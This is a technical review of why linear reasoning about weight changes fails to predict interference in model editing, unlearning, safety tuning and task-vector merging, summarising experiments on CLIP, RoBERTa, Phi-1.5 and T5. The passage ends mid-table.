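# Limits of linear reasoning about interference in model editing, unlearning and safety tuning

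## The linear picture of interference and the ways it can fail

Engineers use model editing, machine unlearning and safety tuning to change one part of a language model's behaviour after its main training, while leaving the rest intact. All three methods change some of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Interference occurs when a change made for one purpose also alters the model's behaviour on something else.

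Editing changes single facts or habits in a model. It is useful because facts go out of date and retraining from scratch is slow and expensive. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) describes editing as the practical alternative, a targeted update that corrects a fact, adds knowledge, removes an unsafe behaviour or adjusts the style and leaves everything else intact. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) gives the usual tests. An edit about the president of Mexico is reliable if the model now answers "Claudia Sheinbaum" to the question used for the edit, and general if it gives the same answer to a rephrasing such as "Who currently leads Mexico?". It has locality if the answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Interference is a failure of locality, and in bad cases the model also loses fluency or reasoning ability.

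Unlearning aims to remove the influence of one set of data, the forget set, while preserving performance on another, the retain set. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) names privacy, copyright and safety as the motives. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model must retain every fact disjoint from the target, a set that is far larger than the forget set and that nobody has written down.

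Safety tuning trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and to behave well in other respects. Here people want isolation in both directions. The tuning should not make the model worse at mathematics, and if a company later fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a smaller dataset) to tutor mathematics, the model should still refuse dangerous requests.

Nobody can test every other behaviour after every change, so people instead argue that the change must be harmless elsewhere because it is small, orthogonal to whatever has to be kept, or limited to one layer. These arguments rely on linear approximations.

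### A step that looks free

Write θ for the weights and L(θ) for the loss on the behaviour to be kept, a number that rises as the model gets worse at it. The gradient g records, for each weight, how fast L rises as that weight increases. If an edit moves the weights by a step d, the first-order approximation predicts

L(θ + d) − L(θ) ≈ g · d,

where g · d multiplies each weight's slope by that weight's movement and adds up the products. The prediction is zero whenever d is orthogonal to g. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, make the argument explicitly for unlearning. They assume that the model is locally linear, so that an unlearning step changes the retained loss by minus the learning rate times the inner product of the unlearning gradient and the retained gradient. If that inner product is negative, they remove the offending part of the step and keep the remainder.

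Orthogonality also seems like a weak constraint, because a model with n weights has n − 1 independent directions orthogonal to any one gradient. In a model with several billion weights, the constraint removes only one independent direction.

The first-order approximation leaves out the fact that the gradient itself changes as the weights move. This is curvature, and the next term of the expansion accounts for it:

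L(θ + d) − L(θ) ≈ g · d + ½ dᵀHd.

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry for two weights gives how fast the loss's slope along one weight changes as the other changes.

The difference appears even in a loss with two weights, L = x + 50y². At the origin, the gradient is (1, 0) and the Hessian's only nonzero entry is 100, for y. A step of length s along y is orthogonal to the gradient, so the first-order approximation predicts no change in loss. The loss actually rises by 50s², which is 0.005 at s = 0.01 and 0.5 at s = 0.1. A step of the same length in the direction of increasing x, which the approximation flags as harmful, raises the loss by s. The step along y therefore does less damage than the step along x when s is below 0.02, but more when s is above 0.02, and five times as much at s = 0.1. Whether a step is small enough for the linear approximation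 to be reliable depends on the curvature.

The first-order approximation is less reliable for trained models, because training drives the gradient towards zero. At a minimum of L, g · d is zero for every d, so the approximation predicts no damage from any edit. Any damage must come from the second-order and higher terms.

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, checked this on networks, small by present standards, that learned one task and then another. Some learned successive groups of image classes, some learned digits and then the same digits after a random rotation, and some went from images to judging the sentiment of sentences. The loss on the old task rose sharply, but the first-order approximation captured little of the rise and in places predicted an improvement. The second-order approximation followed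 the rise well over the first steps and less well afterwards, because higher-order terms also contribute.

In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) measured how large an update to a model's weights can be before it does harm. They computed the update direction for a mixture of mathematics and general web text in OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, then moved the weights along it by trial amounts until the loss on some other text began to rise. When the mixture was mostly mathematics, the web-text loss was about ten times as sharp along this direction as the loss on other tasks, meaning that it began to rise after a step about a tenth as long. Adding web text lengthened the safe step, and at a web-text share of about 0.7 the safe step was the same length for the different tasks. When they trained the model on a billion tokens, the best compromise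 between mathematics and general knowledge was at a share of 0.6, close to the predicted 0.7.

Local reasoning succeeds here, provided it includes terms beyond the gradient, but this success doesn't establish how much of the damage comes from curvature. In the quadratic approximation, the sharpness that Kalra and colleagues measure is the curvature along the step divided by the first-order improvement, so a high value can come from large curvature or from a small first-order improvement.

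### Measuring curvature

The second-order term has no cross terms between eigenvectors of the Hessian, so moving a distance s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ adds ½λs² to it, regardless of movement along the others. Ikram and colleagues note that in trained networks a few eigenvalues are large and most are close to zero, and their method relies on this pattern. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues span what researchers call the sensitive subspace of a behaviour, the weight directions along which that behaviour changes fastest.

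For a model with seven billion weights the Hessian has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so in practice people work with substitutes. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, set out how the main ones relate. For a squared loss ½Σ(f − t)², with f the network's output and t the target, the Hessian splits exactly in two:

H = Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ + Σ (f − t) ∇²f.

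The first sum, the Gauss-Newton matrix, contains only first derivatives of the network's output. The second contains the output's second derivatives with respect to the weights, weighted by the network's errors. It is zero if the network fits the data perfectly or if its output is linear in the weights. For other losses, a generalised Gauss-Newton matrix places the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs between the first derivatives.

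A loss can be sharply curved even when the model's output is linear in the weights. The term 50y² in the example above is the squared loss ½f² of a model with output f = 10y and target zero. The error in the example came from linearising the loss as well as the output. Predicting the change in output (10s) and then computing the loss from it would have given the exact change in loss.

The Fisher information matrix measures how strongly small weight changes alter a model's output probabilities. Its definition is

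F = E[∇log p ∇log pᵀ],

where p is the probability that the model gives to an output, and the average runs over outputs drawn from the model's own distribution. After a small step d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new distributions, a standard measure of how far they differ, is about ½ dᵀFd. For a model that turns its scores into probabilities by the softmax function and trains on cross-entropy loss, as language models ordinarily do, the Fisher matrix equals the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use it to express the loss of a safety skill as ½ dᵀFd, on the idealised assumption that the model starts out optimal for that skill.

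Much published work replaces the model's own outputs in this formula with the labels in the training data. The result is called the "empirical Fisher", or sometimes just "Fisher". Kunstner and colleagues show that it does not in general capture curvature, and that the conditions under which it would approach the true Fisher matrix are unlikely to hold in practice. A paper that says a method protects the "Fisher-sensitive" directions could mean either matrix, so it helps to check which one the method uses.

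Ikram and colleagues approximate the curvature with K-FAC, which takes little compute. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's curvature matrix from two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs.

The null space of a matrix M is the set of directions d with Md = 0, so a change along them does not affect what M measures. Projection confines an update to the null space by removing the part that lies in the directions to be protected. For a single gradient g, the projected step is d − (g · d / g · g) g. For a subspace with orthonormal basis vectors in the columns of U, it is d − UUᵀd. Measured curvature is rarely exactly zero, so in practice people choose a cut-off and treat directions with curvature below it as an approximate null space.

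The choice of matrix to project against determines which updates remain. In the two-weight example, projecting out the gradient leaves only updates along the y axis, where all the curvature is, while projecting out the Hessian's sharp direction leaves only updates along the x axis, where all the slope is. A model with billions of weights has enough directions for an update to avoid both, but finding them requires measuring the gradient and the Hessian's sharp directions.

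### Random updates and real ones

A more general argument for isolation needs no projection. Suppose a behaviour depends on a sensitive subspace of k dimensions in a model with n weights, and an unrelated update points in a random direction. Choose perpendicular axes so that k of them span the subspace. The squared coordinates of a unit step add up to 1, and by symmetry each averages 1/n, so the expected squared overlap with the subspace is k/n. With a thousand sensitive directions and a billion weights, the expected squared overlap is one in a million.

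Springer and colleagues prove a version of this, including a bound on how often a random step overlaps more than expected. They also show that a random step of length η does average damage of η²/(2n) times the trace of F (the sum of its eigenvalues). The average damage therefore depends on the average curvature over all n directions, which is tiny, and the steepest direction contributes little. They offer the theorem as a baseline that real fine-tuning violates. The theorem assumes that updates have no structure and that the sensitive subspace stays fixed throughout training. In real training, the subspace can turn and the trajectory can bend towards it.

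The argument holds up well for random directions. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) moved the weights of three models with seven or eight billion weights in random directions and tested them on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed flat up to some distance and then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they concluded with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of directions leave the refusal score unchanged at a noise scale of 0.01. But when they searched for the worst direction of the same length, the model lost every tested ability at the smallest distance they plotted.

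Fine-tuning fell between the two. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version looked much like a random one. Training for one epoch on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, gave a narrower and steeper landscape. Ten steps on harmful examples wrecked the refusals and left the other scores intact. (These scores count answers as right or wrong. When the team used likelihoods, the landscape was smooth, so a flat benchmark score is compatible with a loss that has already moved.)

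Peng and colleagues measured how much of a new-task update lies along the sharpest directions of the old task's loss and found nearly 10 per cent of it in the top 0.06 per cent of directions. A random update would have had about 0.06 per cent there. Because the loss rises so steeply in those directions, the update caused about a thousand times as much forgetting as a random step of equal length would. Some earlier work, such as *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), had instead treated the displacement caused by a second task as a random vector relative to the first task's Hessian.

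Similar data cannot fully explain the alignment, which also appeared when the network switched from images to text. Peng and colleagues trace it to the weights left by the old task. Training tends to produce low-rank weight matrices, which pass on signals along a few directions and suppress the others. The new task's gradient and the old task's Hessian are both computed by passing signals forwards and backwards through these matrices, so both end up in the same small subspace. The proof covers only linear networks and only the first step of training on the new task. Their experiments support its prediction that the effect is minimal in a single-layer network and jumps when a second layer is added.

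A much larger survey of weights supports the same conclusion. *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 1,200 models, including 500 small fine-tuning add-ons for Mistral-7B, and found that models of the same architecture differ mostly along a few common directions in each layer, whatever their task. Random updates would be unlikely to produce this pattern. However, the pattern does not by itself establish interference, because a particular behaviour need not be fragile along the directions in which models vary.

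### Three meanings of "linear"

Arguments about interference use the word "linear" for three different things, and evidence for one is often quoted in support of another.

In the first sense, the model's outputs are linear in its weights. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) writes this for a single weight matrix W as f(W + ΔW; x) ≈ f(W; x) + J ΔW, where J contains the first derivatives of the outputs and the ΔW it multiplies is the change in the weights, written as one long vector. Theorists have proved that the approximation holds throughout training for infinitely wide networks with random starting weights and a squared loss, and experiments also support it for pretrained language models. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linearised counterpart, and uses the linear version to predict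 how well fine-tuning will go. This kind of linearity can therefore describe a model well, but it does not make the loss linear, as the model with output 10y showed.

The second sense concerns one layer and its inputs. A typical layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W, giving Wa, and then applies a nonlinear function. If an editor adds D to the matrix, the product changes by exactly Da, however large D is. Methods for factual editing build on this property. They treat the input vector that identifies a subject at one layer as a key, and the layer's output vector for it as a value. If D maps a key to zero, the layer returns the old value for that key. This guarantee is exact, but it covers only those keys and assumes that the same keys still reach the layer, which fails if the editor has also changed an earlier layer.

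In the third sense, concepts correspond to directions in the model's activations, the vectors that pass between layers. One direction might represent refusal and another the language of the text. Even if two such directions are orthogonal, training earlier weights to change one concept can also change the other. Suppose that an earlier matrix V acts on an input b, a later matrix W acts on the result, and we measure two concepts along orthogonal directions u and v in the output. The gradient of the first concept with respect to V is Wᵀu bᵀ. For the second concept, on another input c, it is Wᵀv cᵀ. The inner product of the two gradients is (uᵀWWᵀv)(b · c), which is generally not zero even though u · v is. Earlier studies had found that alignment occupies few directions in activation space, but Springer and colleagues' theory requires it to occupy few directions in weight space, so they prove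 a link between the two and then check the weights separately.

### Five ways an isolation claim can fail

An engineer's claim that a change will stay isolated can fail for one or more of the following reasons.

1. **A bad estimate of the protected subspace.** The engineer protects the wrong directions. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) concedes that storage, privacy and access often rule out a complete retain set, and substitutes text close to the forget set plus general text such as WikiText. Wang and colleagues point to the bias this can bring in. In the TOFU benchmark, which consists of fictitious author profiles, the retained data are the other profiles, while the real aim is to preserve the sciences, the humanities and everything else. If the estimated gradient is off by 10 degrees, a step orthogonal to the estimate can still have 17 per cent of the worst possible first-order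 effect. This is not a failure of linearity. With the right gradient, the same linear formula predicts the damage.

2. **Curvature.** The estimate is right and g · d is zero, but ½ dᵀHd is not. Projecting away the sharp directions helps near the starting point. The Hessian changes as the weights move, however, so a projection computed once can go out of date.

3. **Accumulation.** Each change is harmless and the sum is not. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) expands the loss over a sequence of updates and finds that each new step adds its own first- and second-order cost plus a cross term, the sum of all earlier steps times H times the new step. In the two-weight example, ten steps of 0.01 in the same direction along y cost 0.5 together, although ten separate steps from the origin would cost 0.05. The tenth alone costs nineteen times as much as the first. Had the steps gone back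 and forth at random, the cross terms would have cancelled on average and the expected total would have been 0.05. Accumulation does not even need curvature: a small first-order leak, repeated in the same direction a thousand times, is a thousand times larger.

4. **Nonlinear response in later layers.** An argument about one layer can be exact for that layer and for the inputs it covers. Other inputs leave the layer slightly changed, and the rest of the network need not respond in proportion. Take a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through. If its input is −0.1, a shift of 0.05 has no effect, while a shift of 0.2 produces an output of 0.1. The gradient at the starting point is zero in both cases and gives no warning.

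5. **Shared directions.** The behaviour to be changed and the behaviour to be kept depend on the same weight directions. Here too linearity has not failed, since linear reasoning itself predicts the interference. Either g · d is nonzero or, near a minimum where g vanishes, the linearised outputs on the retained data already move. Better curvature estimates do not remove the conflict, and projection only turns it into a different loss, because the part of the update that it cuts away is the part that was doing the work. In the extreme case, which Wang and colleagues have to exclude from their convergence theorem, the unlearning gradient points exactly opposite to the retained one, and after projection nothing is left of the step.

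## Adding and subtracting task vectors

In task arithmetic the edit itself is a sum, which makes it a good first test of linear reasoning. An engineer fine-tunes a model on one task, such as recognising traffic signs, and subtracts the old weights θ₀ from the new weights θ*. The difference, τ = θ* − θ₀, is the task vector. Adding it back to the original model merely restores the fine-tuned weights. The useful discovery, which Ilharco and colleagues published in 2022, is that an engineer can add task vectors from separate training runs and get one model that handles all the tasks. For eight tasks the merged weights are

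θ = θ₀ + α(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ₈),

where the scaling coefficient α is usually a single number between 0 and 1 that the engineer picks by trying values on held-out data. Subtracting a task vector, θ₀ − ατ, makes the model worse at that task, and people use this as a cheap form of unlearning. Task vectors can also work by analogy. If a new task relates to task A as task B relates to task C, then τ_A + (τ_B − τ_C) can serve as its task vector, without any labelled data for the new task.

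An engineer can combine tasks by adding their task vectors, without training on the tasks together or gathering their data in one place. This makes the method attractive, but it also makes its success puzzling. The training run for traffic signs did not involve handwritten digits, yet adding its task vector mostly preserves the model's performance on digits.

### The linear explanation

One natural explanation is that fine-tuning stays in the linear regime, where the weights move so little that the model's outputs remain linear in them. A task vector τ then changes the output on an input x by τ · ∇f(x; θ₀), where ∇f is the gradient of the output. The output changes from two task vectors add up because both vectors multiply the same gradient.

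In this regime, the neural tangent kernel determines what the model learns from its training data. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel is the inner product of the output gradients:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

Suppose the model's output on x′ is too high by e, and the engineer takes one training step on x′ with a squared loss and learning rate η. The weights move by −ηe∇f(x′; θ₀), so the output on x moves by −ηe k(x, x′). If both inputs are photographs of cars, the kernel is probably large, and the model generalises from one to the other. If the kernel is zero, training on x′ has no effect on the output on x. As long as the linear approximation holds, the gradients and the kernel stay fixed, and all of fine-tuning consists of steps like this one.

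Linearity alone doesn't isolate the tasks from each other. Suppose a model outputs w₁ + w₂ on every input, and one task vector changes only w₁ while another changes only w₂. The model is exactly linear in its weights and the two vectors are orthogonal, but each vector changes the output on the other task's inputs as much as on its own. A linear explanation of task arithmetic therefore also requires each task vector to be orthogonal to the output gradients on the other tasks' inputs.

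### Testing the explanation on CLIP

In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) tested the linear explanation on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They fine-tuned its image encoder separately on eight classification datasets of car models, textures, scenes, satellite and aerial images, traffic signs, handwritten digits and house numbers. They did this for three versions of the encoder, ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14. The first two have about the same number of weights but divide the image into patches 32 and 16 pixels wide, respectively. ViT-L/14 has roughly three and a half times as many weights.

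For each fine-tuned model, they also built a linearised one by taking the task vector from ordinary fine-tuning and keeping only its first-order effect on the outputs. If fine-tuning had stayed in the linear regime, the two models would have performed about equally well, but the linearised models were clearly less accurate on single tasks at all three model sizes.

The linear explanation could still hold despite this result, because the nonlinear part of the model might matter for learning one task but contribute nothing when task vectors are added. So the team also merged all eight tasks in both kinds of model, choosing α separately for each. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the normalised accuracy in brackets. Normalised accuracy divides the merged model's accuracy on each task by that of the model with only that task's vector, then averages the results.

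| | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 48.4 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.4 (76.5) | 75.5 (80.0) | 85.1 (88.8) |
| Same task vectors, linearised model | 57.1 (81.9) | 65.0 (85.2) | 75.2 (90.0) |
| Fine-tuning the linearised model itself | 76.5 (85.4) | 81.3 (86.0) | 88.5 (93.5) |

On ViT-B/32, removing the nonlinear part lowered the merged model's performance by 14 points. Task arithmetic had been working in a model outside the linear regime, and part of the merged model's performance came from terms that the linear explanation omits. Task arithmetic therefore does not require linearity.

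The order is reversed in the bracketed figures. The linearised models kept a larger share of their single-task accuracy after merging, so their task vectors interfered less. Their absolute accuracy was still lower because they had started from weaker single-task models. Subtraction showed the benefit more directly. The team removed one task at a time while keeping at least 95 per cent of the model's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. On ViT-B/32, accuracy on the removed task fell from 48.4 to 24.0 per cent with ordinary task vectors, and to 14.8 per cent when the same vectors were applied to the linearised model.

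The last row of the table shows that training the linearised model directly, so that the task vectors suit it, avoids the trade-off. This recovered most of the lost single-task accuracy, and the merged models beat the ordinary ones at all three sizes. Subtraction also improved, to 10.9 per cent on ViT-B/32. But a linearised model takes two to three times as long to run, and training it needs about twice the memory.

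### Weight disentanglement

In place of linearity, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed a condition that they named weight disentanglement. For two tasks, it requires that

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = g₁(x; α₁τ₁) + g₂(x; α₂τ₂) + g₀(x),

where g₁ is zero on every input outside task 1, g₂ is zero on every input outside task 2, and g₀ is zero on the inputs of both tasks. On a traffic sign, the merged model then gives exactly the output it would give with the traffic-sign vector alone. On an input that belongs to neither task, it behaves like the original model.

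The definition does not require g₁ or g₂ to be linear. A model whose output is w₁³ on traffic signs and w₂³ on digits is perfectly disentangled for changes to w₁ and w₂, although it is far from linear. A model whose output is w₁ + w₂ on both is linear but completely entangled.

To measure departures from this ideal, the team counted how often the merged model predicts a different class from the model with the relevant task vector alone:

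ξ(α₁, α₂) = P₁(the two predictions differ) + P₂(the two predictions differ),

where P₁ is the proportion on task 1's test images and P₂ the proportion on task 2's. They computed this error for 400 combinations of α₁ and α₂ between −3 and 3 and drew it as a map. Ordinary ViT-B/32 had a small region of low error around the original weights, and the error grew once both coefficients exceeded 1. This fits the experience that the best coefficient is usually below 1. The low-error region was larger for the linearised models, which explains their higher normalised accuracy.

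Weight disentanglement explains little about why task arithmetic works, because it mostly restates what has to be explained. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues show that it is equivalent to their formal definition of successful task arithmetic. But the restatement separates isolation from linearity, which let them ask where the isolation comes from.

Their evidence suggests that task arithmetic depends on pre-training. With randomly initialised ViT-B/32 encoders, ordinary fine-tuning reached 48.5 per cent on single tasks, but adding the eight task vectors gave 5.5 per cent, about the same as the untrained network. Linearised fine-tuning, also from random initialisation, reached 27.8 per cent on single tasks and 3.8 per cent after merging. A model can thus be exactly linear in its weights and still fail at task arithmetic, as the w₁ + w₂ example suggests.

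The neural tangent kernel of pre-trained CLIP can be split into eigenfunctions, patterns over the inputs from which a linearised model builds whatever it learns. A linearised model trained on aerial photographs used eigenfunctions that were much stronger on aerial photographs than on pictures of cars. If all of a task's eigenfunctions are zero on the other tasks' inputs, its task vector provably cannot disturb those tasks. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because eigenfunctions that are nonzero on other tasks' inputs can still cancel out there.

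### How close fine-tuning can stay to the linear regime

CLIP left the linear regime under ordinary fine-tuning, but an engineer can try to hold a model in it. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* does this by adding a penalty on the distance from the starting weights, so that training minimises

task loss + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖².

Let e₀ be the size of the model's initial error on the training data, K a limit on how fast its outputs change with the weights, and λ the strength of the penalty. After training for a time t, the weights have moved by at most 2Ke₀(1 − e^(−λt))/λ, which never exceeds 2Ke₀/λ. Without the penalty, this limit becomes 2Ke₀t, which grows indefinitely.

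The bound on the gap between the real and the linearised model's outputs is

gap ≤ 2K²e₀(4Me₀/λ + 1) · (t − (1 − e^(−λt))/λ).

Nonlinearity enters the bound through M, and a larger λ shrinks that term. The "+ 1" remains, so the bound keeps growing with training time and is positive even for an exactly linear model, where M is zero. The bound shows what controls the gap, but it can't guarantee that the gap is small after a long training run. The proof also assumes squared loss and gradient descent, whereas the experiments used cross-entropy and the AdamW optimiser.

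The main experiments used RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small low-rank addition to them. On one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, raising λ from 0 to 10 reduced the distance travelled from 0.96 to 0.35 and the gap from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent. At λ = 50, the gap fell slightly further, to 1.06, but accuracy dropped to 74.6 per cent.

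On the other task, judging the sentiment of film reviews, a weak penalty kept the model closer to its starting weights but made the linear approximation worse. With λ = 0.1, the model's distance from those weights fell from 2.52 to 1.59, while the gap rose from 2.79 to 3.40. The gap did not fall below its unpenalised value until λ = 5. At λ = 50 it was 1.71, but accuracy was 2.3 points lower.

The researchers tried to predict how well fine-tuning would go by computing the kernel from 32 training examples per dataset before training. They then divided its largest eigenvalue by its smallest, after adding a small constant to both. When they trained the same matrices on four datasets, the ratios were about 2,320, 451, 39 and 10, and the final accuracies were 73.3, 83.6, 88.2 and 89.5 per cent. Accuracy was higher where the ratio was lower, but four datasets are few, and the ratio predicted accuracy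 less well when the researchers varied which matrices to train. For the largest dataset, computing the kernel took about four minutes and fine-tuning took almost thirteen hours.

These experiments show that linearised models can be very informative about learning a single task. The experiments did not include adding task vectors together, so they do not show how well a nearly linear language model would isolate one task from another.

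Adding task vectors may also work for a reason that doesn't require linear outputs. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, interprets task vectors as approximate gradients. In the simplest case, each task gets one full gradient step from θ₀, so τ₁ = −η∇L₁(θ₀) and τ₂ = −η∇L₂(θ₀). Their sum equals the step that joint training on both tasks would take, for any network. With further training the match becomes approximate, because joint training would compute its next gradient at a point that neither separate run visits. Even when the match is exact, the joint step can harm one task if the two gradients conflict.

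### When addition and subtraction provably work

*When Is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves conditions under which task vectors work in a model that keeps its nonlinear parts. The model is a transformer with one attention layer, followed by a small network whose units output zero for negative inputs. Each task is to choose between two labels. Every input consists of several tokens, some equal to a pattern μ, some to its opposite −μ, and the rest irrelevant. The label depends on whether μ or −μ is more common.

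How two tasks interact depends on the correlation between their patterns, ρ = μ₁ · μ₂. The tasks are irrelevant to each other if ρ is zero, aligned if it is positive and contradictory if it is negative. Li and colleagues studied which values of α work for the weights θ₀ + τ₁ + ατ₂.

When the task vectors are added, the model succeeds on both tasks if ρ ≥ 0 and α ≥ 1 − ρ + β, where β is a small constant. Aligned tasks need a smaller α because the first vector already helps with the second task. But α must not be too large, because the error on task 1 can rise by |α|β. If the tasks are contradictory, no value of α lets the model succeed on both.

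Subtraction is meant to make the model fail at task 2 while keeping task 1. If the tasks are irrelevant to each other, any moderate α ≤ 0 works. If they are contradictory, a negative α within a certain range works. If they are aligned, the theorem guarantees success only when the correlation is not too close to 1, and then only for small α ≥ 0, so it offers no guarantee for actual subtraction (α < 0).

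The proof tracks how fine-tuning changes the network. Attention concentrates on the tokens that carry the task's pattern, and a constant fraction of the rows in the next weight matrix turn towards μ or −μ. When the patterns of two tasks are orthogonal, the rows that respond to one barely respond to the other, so the tasks interfere little even though the network is nonlinear throughout.

The theorem on subtraction is weaker than it may sound, because the model starts from random weights and has never learned task 2. For irrelevant tasks, α = 0 counts as successful unlearning, although it just means the vector isn't added. The theorem also assumes that the input tokens already separate the tasks. The randomly initialised image encoders in the CLIP study had no such separation in their inputs, which may be why addition failed there.

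Li and colleagues checked the predictions on a small vision transformer that classified digits as odd or even. They coloured the digits red or green. In task 1, 95 per cent of odd digits were red and most even ones were green. Task 2 had three versions, in which colour was unrelated to parity, related to it in much the same way as in task 1, or related in the opposite way. For each pair of tasks, they searched for the best α. The table gives the resulting percentage accuracy on each task.

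| Relation between the tasks | Adding task 2 | Removing task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 91.8 and 88.4 (α = 1.4) | 95.0 and 50.3 (α = −0.6) |
| Aligned | 95.6 and 92.5 (α = 0.2) | 95.2 and 90.5 (α = 0) |
| Contradictory | 79.5 and 62.5 (α = 0.6) | 94.2 and 5.0 (α = −1) |

For aligned tasks, the best removal result came from subtracting nothing, which left accuracy on task 2 at 90.5 per cent. For contradictory tasks, accuracy fell to 5.0 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the model had kept the distinction and reversed the labels. For irrelevant tasks, accuracy fell to the level of guessing.

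The same problem appeared in a language model. Li and colleagues trained Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion weights, on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*. They then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book, which they had computed by fine-tuning the original Phi-1.5 on that book alone. They scored the model by the overlap between its output and the original text. At α = −1, the score fell by 37 per cent for the first Harry Potter book, but also by 35 per cent for the second and 15 per cent for *Pride and Prejudice*. The second Harry Potter book, which lost more than *Pride and Prejudice*, also had the higher measured correlation with the first book (0.50, compared with 0.24).

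Linear reasoning would predict the damage to the second Harry Potter book when tasks share directions. A LoRA task vector, made by training only 0.35 per cent as many weights, reduced the loss on the second book to 24 per cent, while the first still lost 36 per cent. The choice of update can therefore reduce this damage.

### Training task vectors to stay apart

If ordinary fine-tuning doesn't isolate tasks well enough, engineers can train the task vectors to do so. Porrello, Buzzega and colleagues (2026), in *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature*, start from a linearised model. There, adding ατ₂ changes the output on an input x from task 1 by exactly αJ(x)τ₂, where J(x) contains the first derivatives of the outputs. The average squared change over task 1's inputs is

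α² τ₂ᵀG₁τ₂, with G₁ the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x).

This G₁ is the Gauss-Newton matrix of task 1 for a squared loss. The method adds this expression to the loss as a penalty while training τ₂, to keep τ₂ out of directions to which task 1's outputs are sensitive. The team computes a K-FAC approximation of each task's matrix once from that task's data, then shares the matrices instead of the data. Computing the approximations for all eight CLIP tasks took four minutes.

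At α = 1, the merged ViT-B/32 reached 85.8 per cent, compared with 76.7 per cent for linearised fine-tuning without the penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning gave 32.0 per cent, below the original model's 48.4 per cent. Eight separate fine-tuned models averaged 90.9 per cent.

These four results give a rough idea of where the interference came from. Replacing the ordinary model with a linearised one recovered about 45 points, so nonlinear effects probably caused most of the collapse. The penalty recovered another 9 points in a model where the linear formula is exact, so those must reflect directions that the tasks shared. This split is approximate because linearised training also produces different task vectors.

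Tuning α removes much of the difference. With α tuned, ordinary fine-tuning reached 73.5 per cent, linearised fine-tuning 78.8 per cent and the penalised version 86.0 per cent. For subtraction, again while preserving at least 95 per cent of ImageNet accuracy, the penalty lowered accuracy on the removed task from 9.3 per cent with linearised fine-tuning alone to 3.4 per cent.

The penalty was less effective for language. Porrello and colleagues used T5-base, an older and fairly small language model, on six tasks, most of which involve judging whether one sentence follows from another. With the best α, the merged model's accuracy was 75.7 per cent with ordinary fine-tuning, 76.9 per cent with the linearised model and 78.7 per cent with the penalty. A method that uses the other tasks' data directly reached 81.3 per cent, which suggests the approximate matrices don't capture all the relevant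 information in that data.

In *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) try a simpler constraint called OrthoReg. For each layer's weight change ΔW, they add the penalty ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖², which pushes the columns of ΔW to be orthogonal to each other and have length 1. The penalty needs no information about the other tasks. It is linked to interference only indirectly, because orthogonal columns within each task's update tend to make the updates of different tasks more orthogonal to each other. The proof assumes that the model is linear and that its output gradients on a task's inputs point roughly along that task's vector.

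In ordinary fine-tuning, OrthoReg raised merged accuracy from 70.3 to 73.4 per cent on ViT-B/32 and from 84.1 to 88.2 per cent on ViT-L/14. Normalised accuracy, which is measured relative to the single-task models, rose much more, from 77.6 to 93.9 per cent and from 89.2 to 100.1 per cent. Liu and colleagues take a value of 100 per cent as a sign that interference has almost disappeared, but much of the rise comes from weaker single-task models. The merged and normalised figures imply that OrthoReg lowered single-task accuracy from about 91 to 78 per cent on ViT-B/32 and from about 94 to 88 per cent on ViT-L/14. The gain of 3 to 4 points in merged accuracy is thus a more reliable measure of the improvement.

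### Scaling coefficients, numbers of tasks and model size

A penalty built on the linear formula may stop working once the weights move too far. *A Spectral Framework for Universal Proxy Regularization in Model Merging* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compares three penalties that are identical for a linear model. The first uses the exact derivatives at θ₀, the second a fixed curvature matrix like Porrello and colleagues', and the third the actual change in the model's outputs. All three use ImageNet pictures in place of the other tasks' data. The table gives the merged model's accuracy in per cent after ordinary, nonlinear fine-tuning on the same eight tasks.

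| Penalty | ViT-B/32, best α | ViT-B/32, α = 1 | ViT-L/14, best α | ViT-L/14, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
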